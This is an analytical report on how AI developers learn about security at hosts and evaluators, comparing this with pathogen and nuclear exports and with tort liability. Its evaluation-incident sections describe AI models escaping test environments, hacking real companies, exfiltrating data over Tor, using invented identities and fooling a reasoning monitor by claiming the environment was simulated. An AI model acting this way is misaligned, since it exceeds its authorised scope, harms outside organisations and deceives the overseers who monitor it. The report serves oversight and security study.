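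When reviewers work on site, the provider vets them individually. OpenAI, for example, can screen Transluce's staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. This is reasonable, but it also lets a company turn away a reviewer who asks awkward questions, so someone other than the company should hear appeals. Transluce can take disputes over the terms of its pilot to the foundation's committee.

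The provider also keeps checking after the weights arrive. If researchers publish a new attack on a chip that the host uses, the provider can tell the broker to stop trusting that chip, but this may shut down the provider's own service for millions of customers. If the provider keeps the service running, the safety of the weights depends on the host's guards until someone repairs or replaces the hardware.

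## How AI developers found out about unsafe test environments in 2026

An evaluator can put outsiders at risk even if it never holds a model's weights, because a model under test acts on the evaluator's computers. This happened at Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that tests AI models for security risks and also publishes advice on protecting weights. Irregular builds simulated company networks, which the model must break into to find a hidden piece of information, called a flag. The networks should have had no internet connection, but some did, and models from four developers used it to enter real companies' systems.

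Irregular probably never held the weights. A model operates a computer by writing commands that another program carries out, so the model and the computer can be in different places. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that reached the internet "from within or while interacting with" Irregular's environment. The tests ran on dedicated infrastructure, separate from Anthropic's sensitive internal systems. Anthropic also had transcripts of what each model wrote and did, and it searched them before contacting Irregular. This suggests that Irregular only had access to the models, though neither company says so outright. OpenAI's account does not mention any transfer of weights.

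### How the news travelled

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from one of its test environments and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then began searching its own records for similar cases on 23 July. It found suspicious transcripts that day and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. The search covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. By 24 July Anthropic had identified three cases, involving six runs, in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

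On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular and the three organisations. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed anything. According to Anthropic, Irregular had not known about the open connection either.

Irregular then reviewed its logs and found that other customers' models had done the same. It told OpenAI on 29 July (OpenAI, 2026). Within eight days, OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face had led, through two other companies, to the discovery of a separate problem with OpenAI's own models.

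Meta confirmed a case the following week, according to a Reuters report in Cyprus Mail. Google confirmed its cases only after the Wall Street Journal reported them in September. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reported that Irregular said it had informed all the developers concerned in late July.

| Developer | When the intrusions happened | How the developer found out | When the public found out |
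|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | January 2026, then from April | Its own searches, in July and August | 30 July for three cases, later for a fourth |
| OpenAI | No date in its statement | Notice from Irregular on 29 July | 4 August |
| Meta | No date in its statement | Notice from Irregular in late July | First week of August |
| Google | May | Notice from Irregular in late July | 18 September |

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one underlying issue from a single test scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that happened to match a real web address. This explains the case OpenAI described, one of Anthropic's and one of Google's. But Anthropic says that its three cases came from three different scenarios. They had the open connection in common, which is worse for customers than an unlucky name because it can affect many tests instead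 of one.

### Google's silence

Google knew about its cases about seven weeks before the public did. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reported that Google had not thought the cases required public disclosure. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google's reasons were that the intrusions had caused the companies no harm and that the model had stopped each time after detecting that it had entered a real service. Google did notify the authorities and made sure that the three companies knew.

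Google's model stopped, but this is weak evidence that it was safe. One of Anthropic's models also stopped on its own, but when Anthropic later reran that test from various points in the transcript, the model usually continued the attack. Google's model may be more reliable, but three runs are too few to show it.

Google's silence probably did little harm to Irregular's other customers, since Irregular says it had already contacted them and fixed the fault. But the silence left outsiders with the wrong count of affected developers. In August ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reported that Irregular's website listed Google as a customer. Irregular had declined to say whether any developers besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected, according to The Record. When Irregular published its own account, before Google had commented, it said it had waited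 for public comments from "all relevant customers". The same post also said, more cautiously, that Irregular had given "some of the relevant parties" time to finish their disclosures.

### The case Anthropic missed

Anthropic wanted to publish quickly in July, so it relied on AI agents to search its transcripts. The agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found those runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The runs contained a fourth case, from January 2026. At least some of Irregular's tests had therefore let models onto the internet for about six months before anybody noticed.

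Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four known cases again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases again is mild evidence that the method works, although Anthropic already knew what they looked like when it designed the scan.

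METR helped expose a case by asking for records. A company that has to give its files to someone else must first work out which files exist, whereas it can end an internal search when it thinks it has found everything.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it considered the cases closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed that everything they saw was simulated. It later concluded that they had discounted strong evidence that the internet was real, and said it should not have relied so heavily on what they wrote about their own beliefs. The later conclusion complicates the argument in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) that the affair is mainly about managing a supplier rather than about four companies losing control of four models. The cases did have a common supplier, and the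 open connection made them possible. But most runs with that connection did no damage, so what the models did with it also mattered.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

Irregular's customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a round of testing involves thousands of simulations. Ordinary security software is of little use for monitoring them because it raises an alarm when it detects hacking, which is what the models are told to do in these tests. Irregular says the intrusions occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after the model had already taken hundreds of steps.

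Anthropic's figures are consistent with that. Its first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. The reviewer would have had to read about 55,000 to have a 95% chance.

Given these numbers, it is understandable that the intrusions were missed. Missing the open connection is harder to excuse, because the hazard was there whether or not a model used it, and anyone could have discovered it by trying to load a web page from inside the test environment. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped. It blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, so each may have assumed that the other had dealt with the question. Neither company's account mentions an inspection of the environment before the tests, like the one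 a laboratory must pass before it receives plague bacteria.

### The AI Security Institute's July runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in the same month, but it had deliberately connected its tests to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that real attackers can go online, so a test without internet access might underestimate a model's abilities. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which it can do as a trusted tester.

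AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July, a model acted against real people or organisations in ways that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5, used in 43 runs, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, used in 35, took the other two. AISI found no evidence that these actions caused harm, though it said that several came close to doing so.

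AISI's own security team discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The monitoring was general protection for AISI's systems and was not designed to watch this test. If the model had used a less conspicuous route, AISI might have taken longer to notice.

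OpenAI learned of the incident from AISI on 3 August, six days after the alarm, and AISI published its report the next day. OpenAI's statement gives no sign that the company had detected anything itself. A developer that gives a government body access to its models and agrees to switch off the filters may have to rely on that body's alarms.

AISI found its problem in three days, whereas Irregular and its customers took about six months, but AISI had an easier job. About 8% of its 122 runs went wrong, so someone who read ten runs picked at random would have had a 59% chance of seeing at least one bad one.

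It also helped that AISI's alarm responded to network traffic. Anthropic later tested several monitors on its own cases. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A monitor that checks where data is going cannot make that mistake. Anthropic says its newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But Anthropic already knew what had gone wrong when it ran these tests, so the next unexpected failure will be harder to catch.

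### Complaints from victims

Developers cannot expect victims to warn them in time. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions into their systems. A public software registry's security systems automatically removed a harmful package about an hour after Mythos 5 uploaded it, but Anthropic had to tell the registry's staff where the package had come from. In AISI's tests, a volunteer who maintained free software refused a malicious contribution, but would have had trouble complaining to AISI because the model had used invented identities.

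Hugging Face was well placed to raise the alarm because it is a technology company with detailed records. It disclosed the intrusion into its systems on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. SC Media reports that Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions. A small firm with weak passwords is easier to break into but much less likely to have such records, and so less likely to raise the alarm.

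Journalists apparently alerted Anthropic to the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April. In the Irregular affair, journalists told the public about Google's cases, but Google already knew about them. OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face did more to uncover the Irregular problem than any victim or reporter, because it gave Anthropic a specific failure to look for. That is a good reason for developers to publish such cases even when nobody has been hurt.

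### Secrets planted at hosting companies

A customer can also test a recipient without its cooperation. HD Moore, chief research officer at the cybersecurity company Dragos, tested AI hosting companies this way between July and November 2026. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reported that his team sent nearly two million prompts containing bait, such as working keys to test accounts and web addresses that nobody had a legitimate reason to visit. The team then waited to see whether anyone used them.

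Moore put each secret into only one request to one provider, so if someone later used a secret, Moore knew which request had leaked, according to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. Many requests to AI models go through resellers, which choose a host for the customer, so either the reseller or the host could have leaked a secret. To tell which, Moore sent otherwise identical requests to the same model through different resellers and compared which secrets were later used.

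Dragos published the results on 19 November. Moore found signs that intruders had broken into at least three hosting companies. The intruders had taken a couple of hundred keys to test accounts on Amazon's cloud, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the host had rejected before the model ran, so Moore concluded that somebody was copying the data as it entered the host's systems.

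Other leaks did not require a break-in. Several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Computers at a Chinese AI laboratory visited the secret addresses in more than half of the requests sent to its models from July to October, and in about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or no retention. Somebody in China opened one link 24 days after Moore sent it, according to Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers*.

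Techno-Science points out that the experiment does not show that all AI providers disclose their customers' conversations. The experiment also concerned prompts, not weights, and an intruder who can copy requests at the entrance to a host's systems cannot necessarily reach the machines that hold the model. But a developer with weights at one of those three hosts would want to know about the intruder, and Moore found out without seeing the host's logs or asking for an audit. Dragos notified the affected providers, and some of them may have first learned of the problem that way.

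Bait, such as a fake key, gives few false alarms because nobody has an innocent reason to use it. A lack of alarms proves much less, since a thief who copies a key and never tries it goes unnoticed. The fake weights on Anthropic's 2024 list of planned safeguards would also give few false alarms but miss a thief who never used them.

Developers could use the technique on test environments too. Before a test, the developer could run a small program inside the evaluator's network that tries to contact a web address only the developer watches. A visit to that address would prove the network was open. This would have taken very little effort at Irregular, and it would have worked even if nobody there knew how the network was set up.

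### A right to hear about faults later

A commentary in SC Media, a publication for security professionals, proposes that testing contracts cover faults the evaluator discovers months after a test. Contracts usually require an evaluator to report problems in the customer's own tests, such as exposed data or passwords. Under the proposal, the evaluator would also have to report any serious fault in an environment the customer's tests had used, even if it found the fault during another customer's test.

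The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the model's safeguards, the intended targets and the actual internet access. If a fault emerged later, the customer could require the evaluator to check the records of all past runs and report which ones were affected. SC Media argues that this is very hard without preparation, because logs expire and engineers change settings without noting which tests used them.

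The notice requirement would probably have made little difference in July. Irregular told OpenAI two days after it heard from Anthropic, and a contract is unlikely to have produced a much faster warning. The long delay came earlier, when Irregular did not know about the fault and so could not report it.

The records would have been more useful. Anthropic's instructions to the model ruled out internet access, and a record showing an open connection would have contradicted them from the first run. But the record would have to come from a measurement, because if Irregular had copied in the setting it intended to use, the record would have repeated the mistake and made it look official.

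The January case that Anthropic missed is the best argument for a right to have past runs checked. Anthropic could have found it in July with a list of every run that used a faulty environment. To make that list, Irregular would have needed records at least six months old, so a contract should also specify how long the evaluator must keep its records. Small customers would benefit most from such a list, since few of them could search 141,000 transcripts in two days.

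An evaluator's customers are often competitors, and a notice about a fault in one company's test could reveal what that company was testing. The proposal sensibly limits the notice to the shared environment and the recipient's own runs. It is harder to decide which faults are serious enough to report. SC Media suggests "material" defects, but the evaluator would decide which of its own mistakes are material, and it has a reputation to protect. Contracts could instead list the clearest cases, which should include any unplanned connection to the internet, whether or not a model used it.

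Developers are already tightening their terms. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). OpenAI promised to review how it and its testers agree on isolation, monitoring and incident notices. Irregular said it would document each test's set-up with its customers, recheck invented names before every run and agree in advance on how to share evidence such as transcripts.

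All these terms protect the evaluator's customers. The companies whose systems the models entered had no contract with Irregular, so a customer's right to notice would not have helped them. Unless the law required someone to notify them, they depended on Irregular or a developer choosing to contact them. When Anthropic published its account on 30 July, it was still trying to reach one of these companies.

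## How suppliers of pathogens and nuclear material learned about conditions abroad

A laboratory that sends a virus abroad, or a government that exports uranium, needs the receiving country's permission to send inspectors. Suppliers have mostly relied on invited visits, written reports and colleagues who knew the site. There are enough records of American and Canadian dealings with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and of American visits to foreign nuclear sites, to judge how well these methods worked.

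People often confuse the roles of the Wuhan institute's foreign partners. NIH funded research there through EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit. The University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston collaborated with the institute and reportedly helped to train its technicians. A Canadian government laboratory supplied it with viruses. Funders and collaborators often have a better chance than a provider to find out how a laboratory works. What they knew about the institute is a separate question from where Covid-19 began, which remains in dispute.

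### Tours of the Wuhan laboratory

In late 2017 Ping Chen, who represented NIH's infectious disease institute in China, toured the Wuhan institute's new BSL-4 laboratory, the first in the country. Chen's *Summary on China's Bio-safety Protection Level 4 (P4) laboratory* describes each floor, from the water treatment at the bottom to the air filters at the top. Her guide, a technician, told her that the staff had to learn everything from scratch and relied on colleagues who had worked in such laboratories abroad. The French laboratory that had helped with construction had not taught them how to run the facility. Chen concluded that they needed help with training.

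The US embassy in Beijing reported similar news to Washington on 19 January 2018. In a cable titled *China Opens First Bio Safety Level 4 Laboratory*, the embassy wrote that the laboratory had "a serious shortage of appropriately trained technicians and investigators needed to safely operate" it. The embassy also complained of unclear government rules. For instance, the institute had permission to study Ebola virus, but the government would not let it import any. Many of these details also appear in Chen's summary, so the cable probably draws on her tour, and the two documents should not count as independent findings.

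The visitors seem to have learned about the shortage from their hosts. The Washington Post's *State Department cables warned of safety issues at Wuhan lab studying bat* (2020), an opinion column, quotes a less redacted version of the cable, which attributes the point to conversations with scientists at the laboratory. Staff who want foreign help with training have a good reason to admit that they need it, but much less reason to tell a visiting official about an accident, and the official is unlikely to discover one on a tour.

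The column also claimed that the cable warned that the institute's work on bat coronaviruses risked a new SARS-like pandemic. The released text does not support this. It says that such viruses could pass from bats to people and that scientists should therefore keep monitoring bats. The South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* found no safety concern about the coronavirus research in either 2018 cable, though both have redactions. The US consulate in Wuhan sent the second cable in April, after a visit in late March. It treated the staff shortage as an opportunity for exchanges between experts. Its title, listed in ODNI's *Document Index* (2026), a list of papers released by the US intelligence director's office, is "China Virus Institute Welcomes More U.S. Cooperation on Global Health Security".

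The shortage concerned the BSL-4 laboratory. Shi Zhengli, who led the institute's coronavirus research, later told the journal *Science* that her group did that work in BSL-2 and BSL-3 laboratories. The American visitors had therefore written about the newest and strictest building, while much of the NIH-funded research took place at lower biosafety levels.

Even the visits depended on the institute's cooperation. In December 2017 the consulate reported that the institute had cancelled a meeting to prepare for a visit by the consul general, according to U.S. Right to Know, which obtained the cable through a lawsuit. The State Department released the January 2018 cable only in July 2020, also after a lawsuit, as CNN (2020) reported. Until then, another laboratory considering sending viruses to Wuhan could not have read what the American officials had written.

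### What EcoHealth had to monitor

EcoHealth received nearly $8 million from NIH between May 2014 and July 2021, according to The Intercept (2023), and passed some of it to the Wuhan institute. Under federal rules, the grant's conditions also applied to the institute, and EcoHealth was responsible for making sure the institute met them.

NIH later compared EcoHealth's agreements with these rules and wrote to EcoHealth that the agreements did not clearly state when reports were due or what they had to contain. NIH also did not receive the reports when it asked for them. The rules also required a term giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the recipient's records. Without such a term, a grantee has no contractual right to see the recipient's laboratory notebooks.

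In July 2021, seven years after the funding began, Michael Lauer, the NIH official in charge of outside grants, was still asking EcoHealth for basic documents: its agreements with the laboratories it funded and the audit reports on them (Lauer 2021).

HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) concluded that NIH had identified possible risks in the research but did not monitor EcoHealth effectively or act in time when EcoHealth broke some requirements. NIH did not follow up on one progress report until it was almost two years overdue, according to Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023).

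That report mattered because a special condition of the grant required EcoHealth to stop the experiment and tell NIH immediately if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. The inspector general found that EcoHealth had not given immediate notice of an experiment in which a virus grew unusually well in mice. EcoHealth disputed this, saying it had reported the result in an earlier progress report. The condition was sensible, but it required EcoHealth to report results that it could learn only from Wuhan.

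When NIH asked for the underlying data, EcoHealth could not get it. TheBlaze, a conservative news site, citing the audit, reported that EcoHealth officials confirmed the Wuhan institute had not responded to their request. The audit also found that EcoHealth had improperly charged $89,171 to its grants, about 1% of the nearly $8 million. A grantee can therefore account for almost all of its grant money and still be unable to obtain a foreign laboratory's records.

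NIH had similar trouble with other foreign recipients. In a separate audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that NIH had not received 81 of the 109 audit reports required from foreign grant recipients. These reports deal mainly with money and compliance and would not normally reveal a broken air filter, but an agency that does not notice when an audit is missing is unlikely to notice subtler signs of trouble.

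The penalties came late. In September 2023, the US health department barred the Wuhan institute from government funding for ten years. It suspended EcoHealth in May 2024, and in January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. These penalties protected the government's money and perhaps made other grantees more careful. But they could not improve safety in Wuhan, and barring the institute removed one of its few remaining reasons to answer American questions.

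The US government has also supported many other laboratories abroad. In June 2026 the US intelligence director's office (ODNI) announced that the US had funded more than 120 "biolabs" in over 30 countries (*DNI Gabbard Reveals Evidence of U.S. Taxpayer-Funded Global Biolab Program*, 2026). The term is broad, so the count does not show how many of them hold dangerous pathogens. The announcement mentioned an earlier warning that one laboratory in Ukraine probably held such pathogens and was at risk of Russian attack or seizure. An inspection before the war might have found that laboratory safe.

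### Canada's shipment to Wuhan

In March 2019, Canada's National Microbiology Laboratory in Winnipeg sent the Wuhan institute, at the institute's request, samples of 15 strains of Ebola virus and henipaviruses, the group that includes Nipah virus. The Chinese government had presumably changed its position on Ebola imports since the embassy's cable of January 2018.

The Winnipeg laboratory did ask some questions first. According to emails released under Canada's access-to-information law, its scientific director wanted to know what the research was and why it required Canadian samples. He also said that the institute claimed to have the right certificates but had not supplied them. A colleague replied that he trusted the group.

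The two laboratories apparently did not sign a material transfer agreement, a point critics emphasized. An agreement like the standard American one could have restricted what the institute did with the viruses and whether it passed them on, but it might have done little for safety. The Public Health Agency of Canada, which runs the Winnipeg laboratory, said the shipment had followed the applicable laws and procedures. If so, the procedures allowed a provider to rely heavily on a colleague's word about the recipient. Canada's requirement that exporters take "reasonable care" evidently permits this.

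The Winnipeg laboratory did have some first-hand knowledge of the institute. One of its leading Ebola researchers had travelled to Wuhan to help train staff for the BSL-4 laboratory, so she probably knew more about their skills than an official could learn on a tour. As the institute's main collaborator in Winnipeg, she also had an interest in the shipment going ahead. Canada dismissed her in January 2021, after its intelligence service concluded that she had concealed ties to Chinese institutions. The agency has said that the shipment was unrelated to her removal. Whether or not she did anything wrong, a provider should not rely on a collaborator as its only source of information about the recipient's safety.

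No public document suggests that anyone in Winnipeg had seen the embassy's remarks, made 14 months earlier, on the shortage of trained staff. The remarks would not have been a decisive reason to refuse, because the institute might have trained more people since. But the scientific director could have used them to ask whether it had, which would have been a much better question than whether the institute had a certificate.

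### American uranium in other countries

The United States has exported nuclear material for decades, including highly enriched uranium, which can be used in a research reactor or a bomb. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) examined what the US government knew about the security of this material. The United States had 27 cooperation agreements with foreign partners at the time. US law required each agreement to include the partner's guarantee that it would maintain adequate physical security and would not transfer the material to anyone else without American consent.

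None of the agreements specifically gave American officials the right to check that security. Most provided for "review and consultations" about it, which did not guarantee access to the sites. Governments generally regard the protection of nuclear sites as a national responsibility, and the security guidelines of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated nuclear body, are voluntary. The IAEA inspects many sites to check that a country has not diverted material to weapons, but not to assess how well the material is protected from theft.

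American teams therefore visited by permission. Their records show 55 visits between 1994 and 2010, or about three a year. A later study, GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), counted individual sites for a more recent period:

| | 1994 to 2010 | April 2009 to March 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What GAO counted | 55 visits | 43 sites, assessed 53 times |
| Met IAEA guidelines | 27 | 32 |
| Did not meet them | 21 | 13 |
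| Result unknown | 7 | none listed |

In the second column, 32 and 13 add up to 45, not 43, and GAO does not explain the difference. Depending on which figure is right, between 70% and 74% of the sites met the guidelines. GAO called this an improvement on the earlier period, when teams recorded a pass on 49% of their visits. It probably was, but the comparison is inexact because the first column counts visits, the second counts sites, and the periods overlap.

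These percentages cover only the sites the teams visited, not all the foreign sites with American material. The teams gave priority to sites with the most dangerous material and to sites with known weaknesses, which would make the results look worse than conditions overall. They also needed the host government's permission to visit, which might have had the opposite effect.

### Sites that nobody visited

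The officials aimed to visit every country with enough American material to require the strictest protection at least once every five years. The threshold for this level, Category I, is 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium or 2 kilograms of separated plutonium. In 2011, GAO estimated that the officials had met the goal for two countries since 1987 and missed it for 21. GAO also identified 12 facilities that had received Category I quantities of uranium and that the officials had never visited.

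The need for consent doesn't fully explain these gaps. The State Department said its partners had let the teams into every site they asked to see. If so, the agencies hadn't asked often enough. They had no agreed plan for choosing sites, and they didn't know where all the material was. In 1993 they were able to confirm the location of only 1,160 of an estimated 17,500 kilograms of exported uranium, or less than 7%. GAO's *Obstacles to U.S. Ability To Control and Track Weapons-Grade Uranium Supplied Abroad* (1982) had already described the government's main tracking system as incomplete and inaccurate.

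Energy Department officials argued that the best measure of the visits' success was the absence of thefts. They knew of none since the 1970s, when somebody stole two rods of low-enriched fuel. GAO objected that this is a poor measure when nobody has a reliable inventory. For a similar reason, the absence of confirmed thefts of model weights is weak evidence that the weights are secure.

GAO recommended a full inventory, a systematic plan for visits and, in new agreements, a right of access. The agencies disagreed with most of this. They thought a right of access might damage delicate relationships and lead partners to demand the same right at American sites. GAO replied that such terms could be negotiated, since the recent arrangements with India included a stronger access provision.

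The agencies later did much of what they had resisted. According to GAO, they completed an initial inventory of exported highly enriched uranium in 2013, adopted a formal method for choosing sites and visited the countries with Category I quantities. They did not obtain the right of access. The State Department told GAO in 2015 that it had not tried to because it did not believe partners would accept such a right. Congress had not changed the law by September 2016.

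The 2015 study found 11 sites that no American team had visited for at least 20 years. Together, they held almost 3,600 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium. The Energy Department agreed that teams should try to visit them. Tabirian (2015), in *NNSA*, reported for a trade newsletter that soon afterwards a team was planning to visit one of the sites within six months.

It is unclear whether anyone visited the rest. GAO has marked its 2015 recommendation as implemented, but the explanation repeats its text about the 2011 recommendations and cites work finished in September 2014. That was a year before the study appeared, so the work cannot show what the agencies did in response. GAO does not appear to have published a later count of visits.

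### What a visit can reveal

Visits work best for checking things that are expensive to install and hard to hide. At one site, an American team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO staff later saw a fence under construction there and an armed guard outside, but could not enter the building. Officials at another site learned "quite a lot" from their American visitors. At a third, staff described the visit as a "tour" and had received no written recommendations.

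Hosts who must consent to a visit also know when it will happen and, like Dugway, have time to prepare. They can put their best guards on duty that morning, and the visitor will not see an ordinary night shift. But they cannot build a perimeter fence in the week before, so an announced visit still provides useful information about equipment, though much less about the staff's habits.

Even an honest host and a careful visitor are likely to miss short-lived faults. If a team visits once every five years and a fault lasts six months, the visit has a one in ten chance of happening during the fault. The open internet connections at Irregular lasted about six months. A nuclear site's fences change slowly enough for occasional visits to be worthwhile, but someone can change a computer network's settings in a minute. An AI developer therefore needs frequent automatic checks on a host's network,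 and can keep human visits for guards, doors and repair procedures.

Visits improve security only if someone acts on the problems they find. The United States took five years or longer to return after 13 of the 21 nuclear visits that found problems. At a research reactor in the early 2000s, the site supervisor rejected the team's findings, arguing that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. Another country refused offers of security equipment for nine years. The United States had never used its right to demand its material back, which applied only in narrow circumstances, such as the partner testing a nuclear weapon, and did not cover poor security.

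The United States had more success getting access to sites when the partner wanted something. In two cases since 2000, a team visited the sites concerned after countries applied for a licence to receive more American highly enriched uranium. An AI developer often has the same advantage, because a host or customer that holds one model usually wants the next. The developer can ask for an inspection or repairs before it sends the new weights. This does little to protect the old copy if the recipient no longer wants new models.

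The United States could also persuade partners to give up material they no longer needed. By 2011 it had brought back more than 1,240 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from two dozen places, including Chile, Romania and Thailand. Removing the uranium was a better remedy for a badly guarded reactor than another visit, and the Americans could weigh the material that was returned.

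## When a provider is liable for a recipient's carelessness

Canada's laboratory in Winnipeg and the American agencies that exported uranium often knew little about conditions at the recipients' facilities. If a careless recipient injures someone, that person may also sue the provider, and the result can depend on what the provider knew. Such claims mostly fall under tort law, which lets people seek compensation from someone they had no contract with. American judges often follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of case law, though its sections bind a court only if that court adopts them.

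Under § 315, a person generally has no duty to control someone else's conduct to protect a third person, unless they have a special relationship with the dangerous person or the victim. The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). According to the complaint, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who held Poddar briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

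The court allowed Tarasoff's parents to pursue a claim that the therapists should have warned her, because the therapists' relationship with their patient, Poddar, gave them a duty to protect people he threatened. The police had also heard about the threat, but they owed Tarasoff no duty because they had no such relationship with Poddar, and knowing about a danger does not by itself create a duty.

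A court probably wouldn't treat a developer and its cloud host like a therapist and patient. The developer doesn't supervise the host's staff and has no professional skill in judging them. If special relationships were the only exception, most providers would be safe from these claims.

### Supplying something dangerous

A provider, however, hands over the dangerous thing rather than merely standing by. American courts are much more willing to impose a duty on someone whose own act created a risk, as they did after the anthrax letters of 2001. Robert Stevens, who worked for a publisher in Florida, died after inhaling anthrax from one of the letters. His widow sued the US government and Battelle, a private research institute, claiming that the anthrax had come from them and that their security was poor. The government replied that it could not control an unknown criminal and owed no duty to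 a stranger.

In *United States of America v. Stevens* (2008), the Supreme Court of Florida held that a laboratory handling dangerous material must take reasonable care to keep it from being stolen and spread. The court was answering a question about state law from a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit. The Florida court relied partly on § 302B of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, under which a person can be negligent by giving someone else an opportunity to commit a crime, and it said that the duty grows with the risk.

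The widow alleged that someone had taken the anthrax either from the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick or from another facility the Army had sent it to. The case mainly concerned a laboratory's duty to guard its own material, so the decision only indirectly supports a claim over theft at a recipient. The court also ruled only that the lawsuit could continue. The government settled for $2.5 million in 2011, and no court decided whether it had been careless.

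Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applies similar reasoning to model weights. He imagines a developer that gives a trusted tester a copy of a model too dangerous to release. The developer doesn't check the tester properly, so it fails to discover that a malicious insider has already compromised it. If the insider steals the model and uses it to hurt people, Ramakrishnan thinks the developer can be liable for negligence. Product liability, the special law on defective products, would not apply because the developer did not distribute the model commercially.

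In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a university takes custody of a model's weights, fine-tunes them carelessly and misdiagnoses a patient. He would hold only the university responsible, unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university was prone to carelessness.

The two examples seem to require different amounts of checking, but they are consistent if the duty depends on the danger, as the Florida court said. In that case, a developer that shares Mythos 5 without its safeguards should investigate the recipient much more thoroughly than one that shares a model no better than those anyone can download.

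A judge could still reject such a claim before it reached a jury. Courts have ruled that car dealers don't have to check whether customers have driving licences, partly because selling cars is an ordinary activity. Developers could argue that renting cloud computers is equally ordinary, but that argument is weaker when the files on those computers could help a thief kill many people.

### Recipients the provider knew to be unfit

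Negligent entrustment is a narrower claim. Under § 390, someone who supplies a chattel (a movable object) is liable for physical harm if they know or have reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. According to Lexplug's summary for law students, the court in *Vince v. Wilson*, a leading Vermont case, extended liability to anyone who supplies a car, or the money for one, to a driver they know to be incompetent.

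Whether a weights file counts as a chattel is unsettled, though the drives that OpenAI's representative carried to Los Alamos surely do. A bigger obstacle for an injured person is that courts tend to presume a business customer is competent. In *Buschlen v. Ford Motor Co* (Michigan Court of Appeals, 1982), Ford had supplied a die, a tool for shaping material, to Sebewaing Industries. The entrustment claim against Ford failed because the plaintiffs had not shown that Ford had special notice of anything unsafe about Sebewaing. A developer that sends weights to Amazon or Google could raise the same defence until somebody reports a specific problem at that company.

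The defence depends on fine distinctions between degrees of knowledge. A provider has actual knowledge if it is aware of the problem. It has reason to know if it already holds information from which a reasonable person would infer the problem. It should have known if reasonable enquiries would have revealed the problem. *Elements Defined*, a chapter of a legal treatise, explains that "should know" creates a duty to investigate, but "reason to know" does not.

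A provider may also suspect a problem and avoid confirming it. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as knowing a fact if it believed the fact was very probably true and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Tort courts need not use that exact test, but a provider that meets it is unlikely to persuade a jury that it was innocent.

The following invented cases all concern a host whose former employees can still log in to the servers that hold a developer's weights:

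| What the developer knew | What happened | Likely result if it sends new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | An auditor reported the old logins | Entrustment and ordinary negligence claims are both strong |
| Reason to know | The host's security chief mentioned that nobody closes accounts when staff leave | Both claims are possible |
| Should have known | A routine check would have revealed the logins, but nobody made one | The entrustment claim probably fails, but an ordinary negligence claim may succeed |
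| Deliberate ignorance | A manager suspected the problem and cancelled the audit to avoid proof | A court may treat the developer as if it knew |

Sending each new model is also a new transfer. A developer that honestly thought well of a host in March may have received a bad report about it by September, when it sends the next set of weights.

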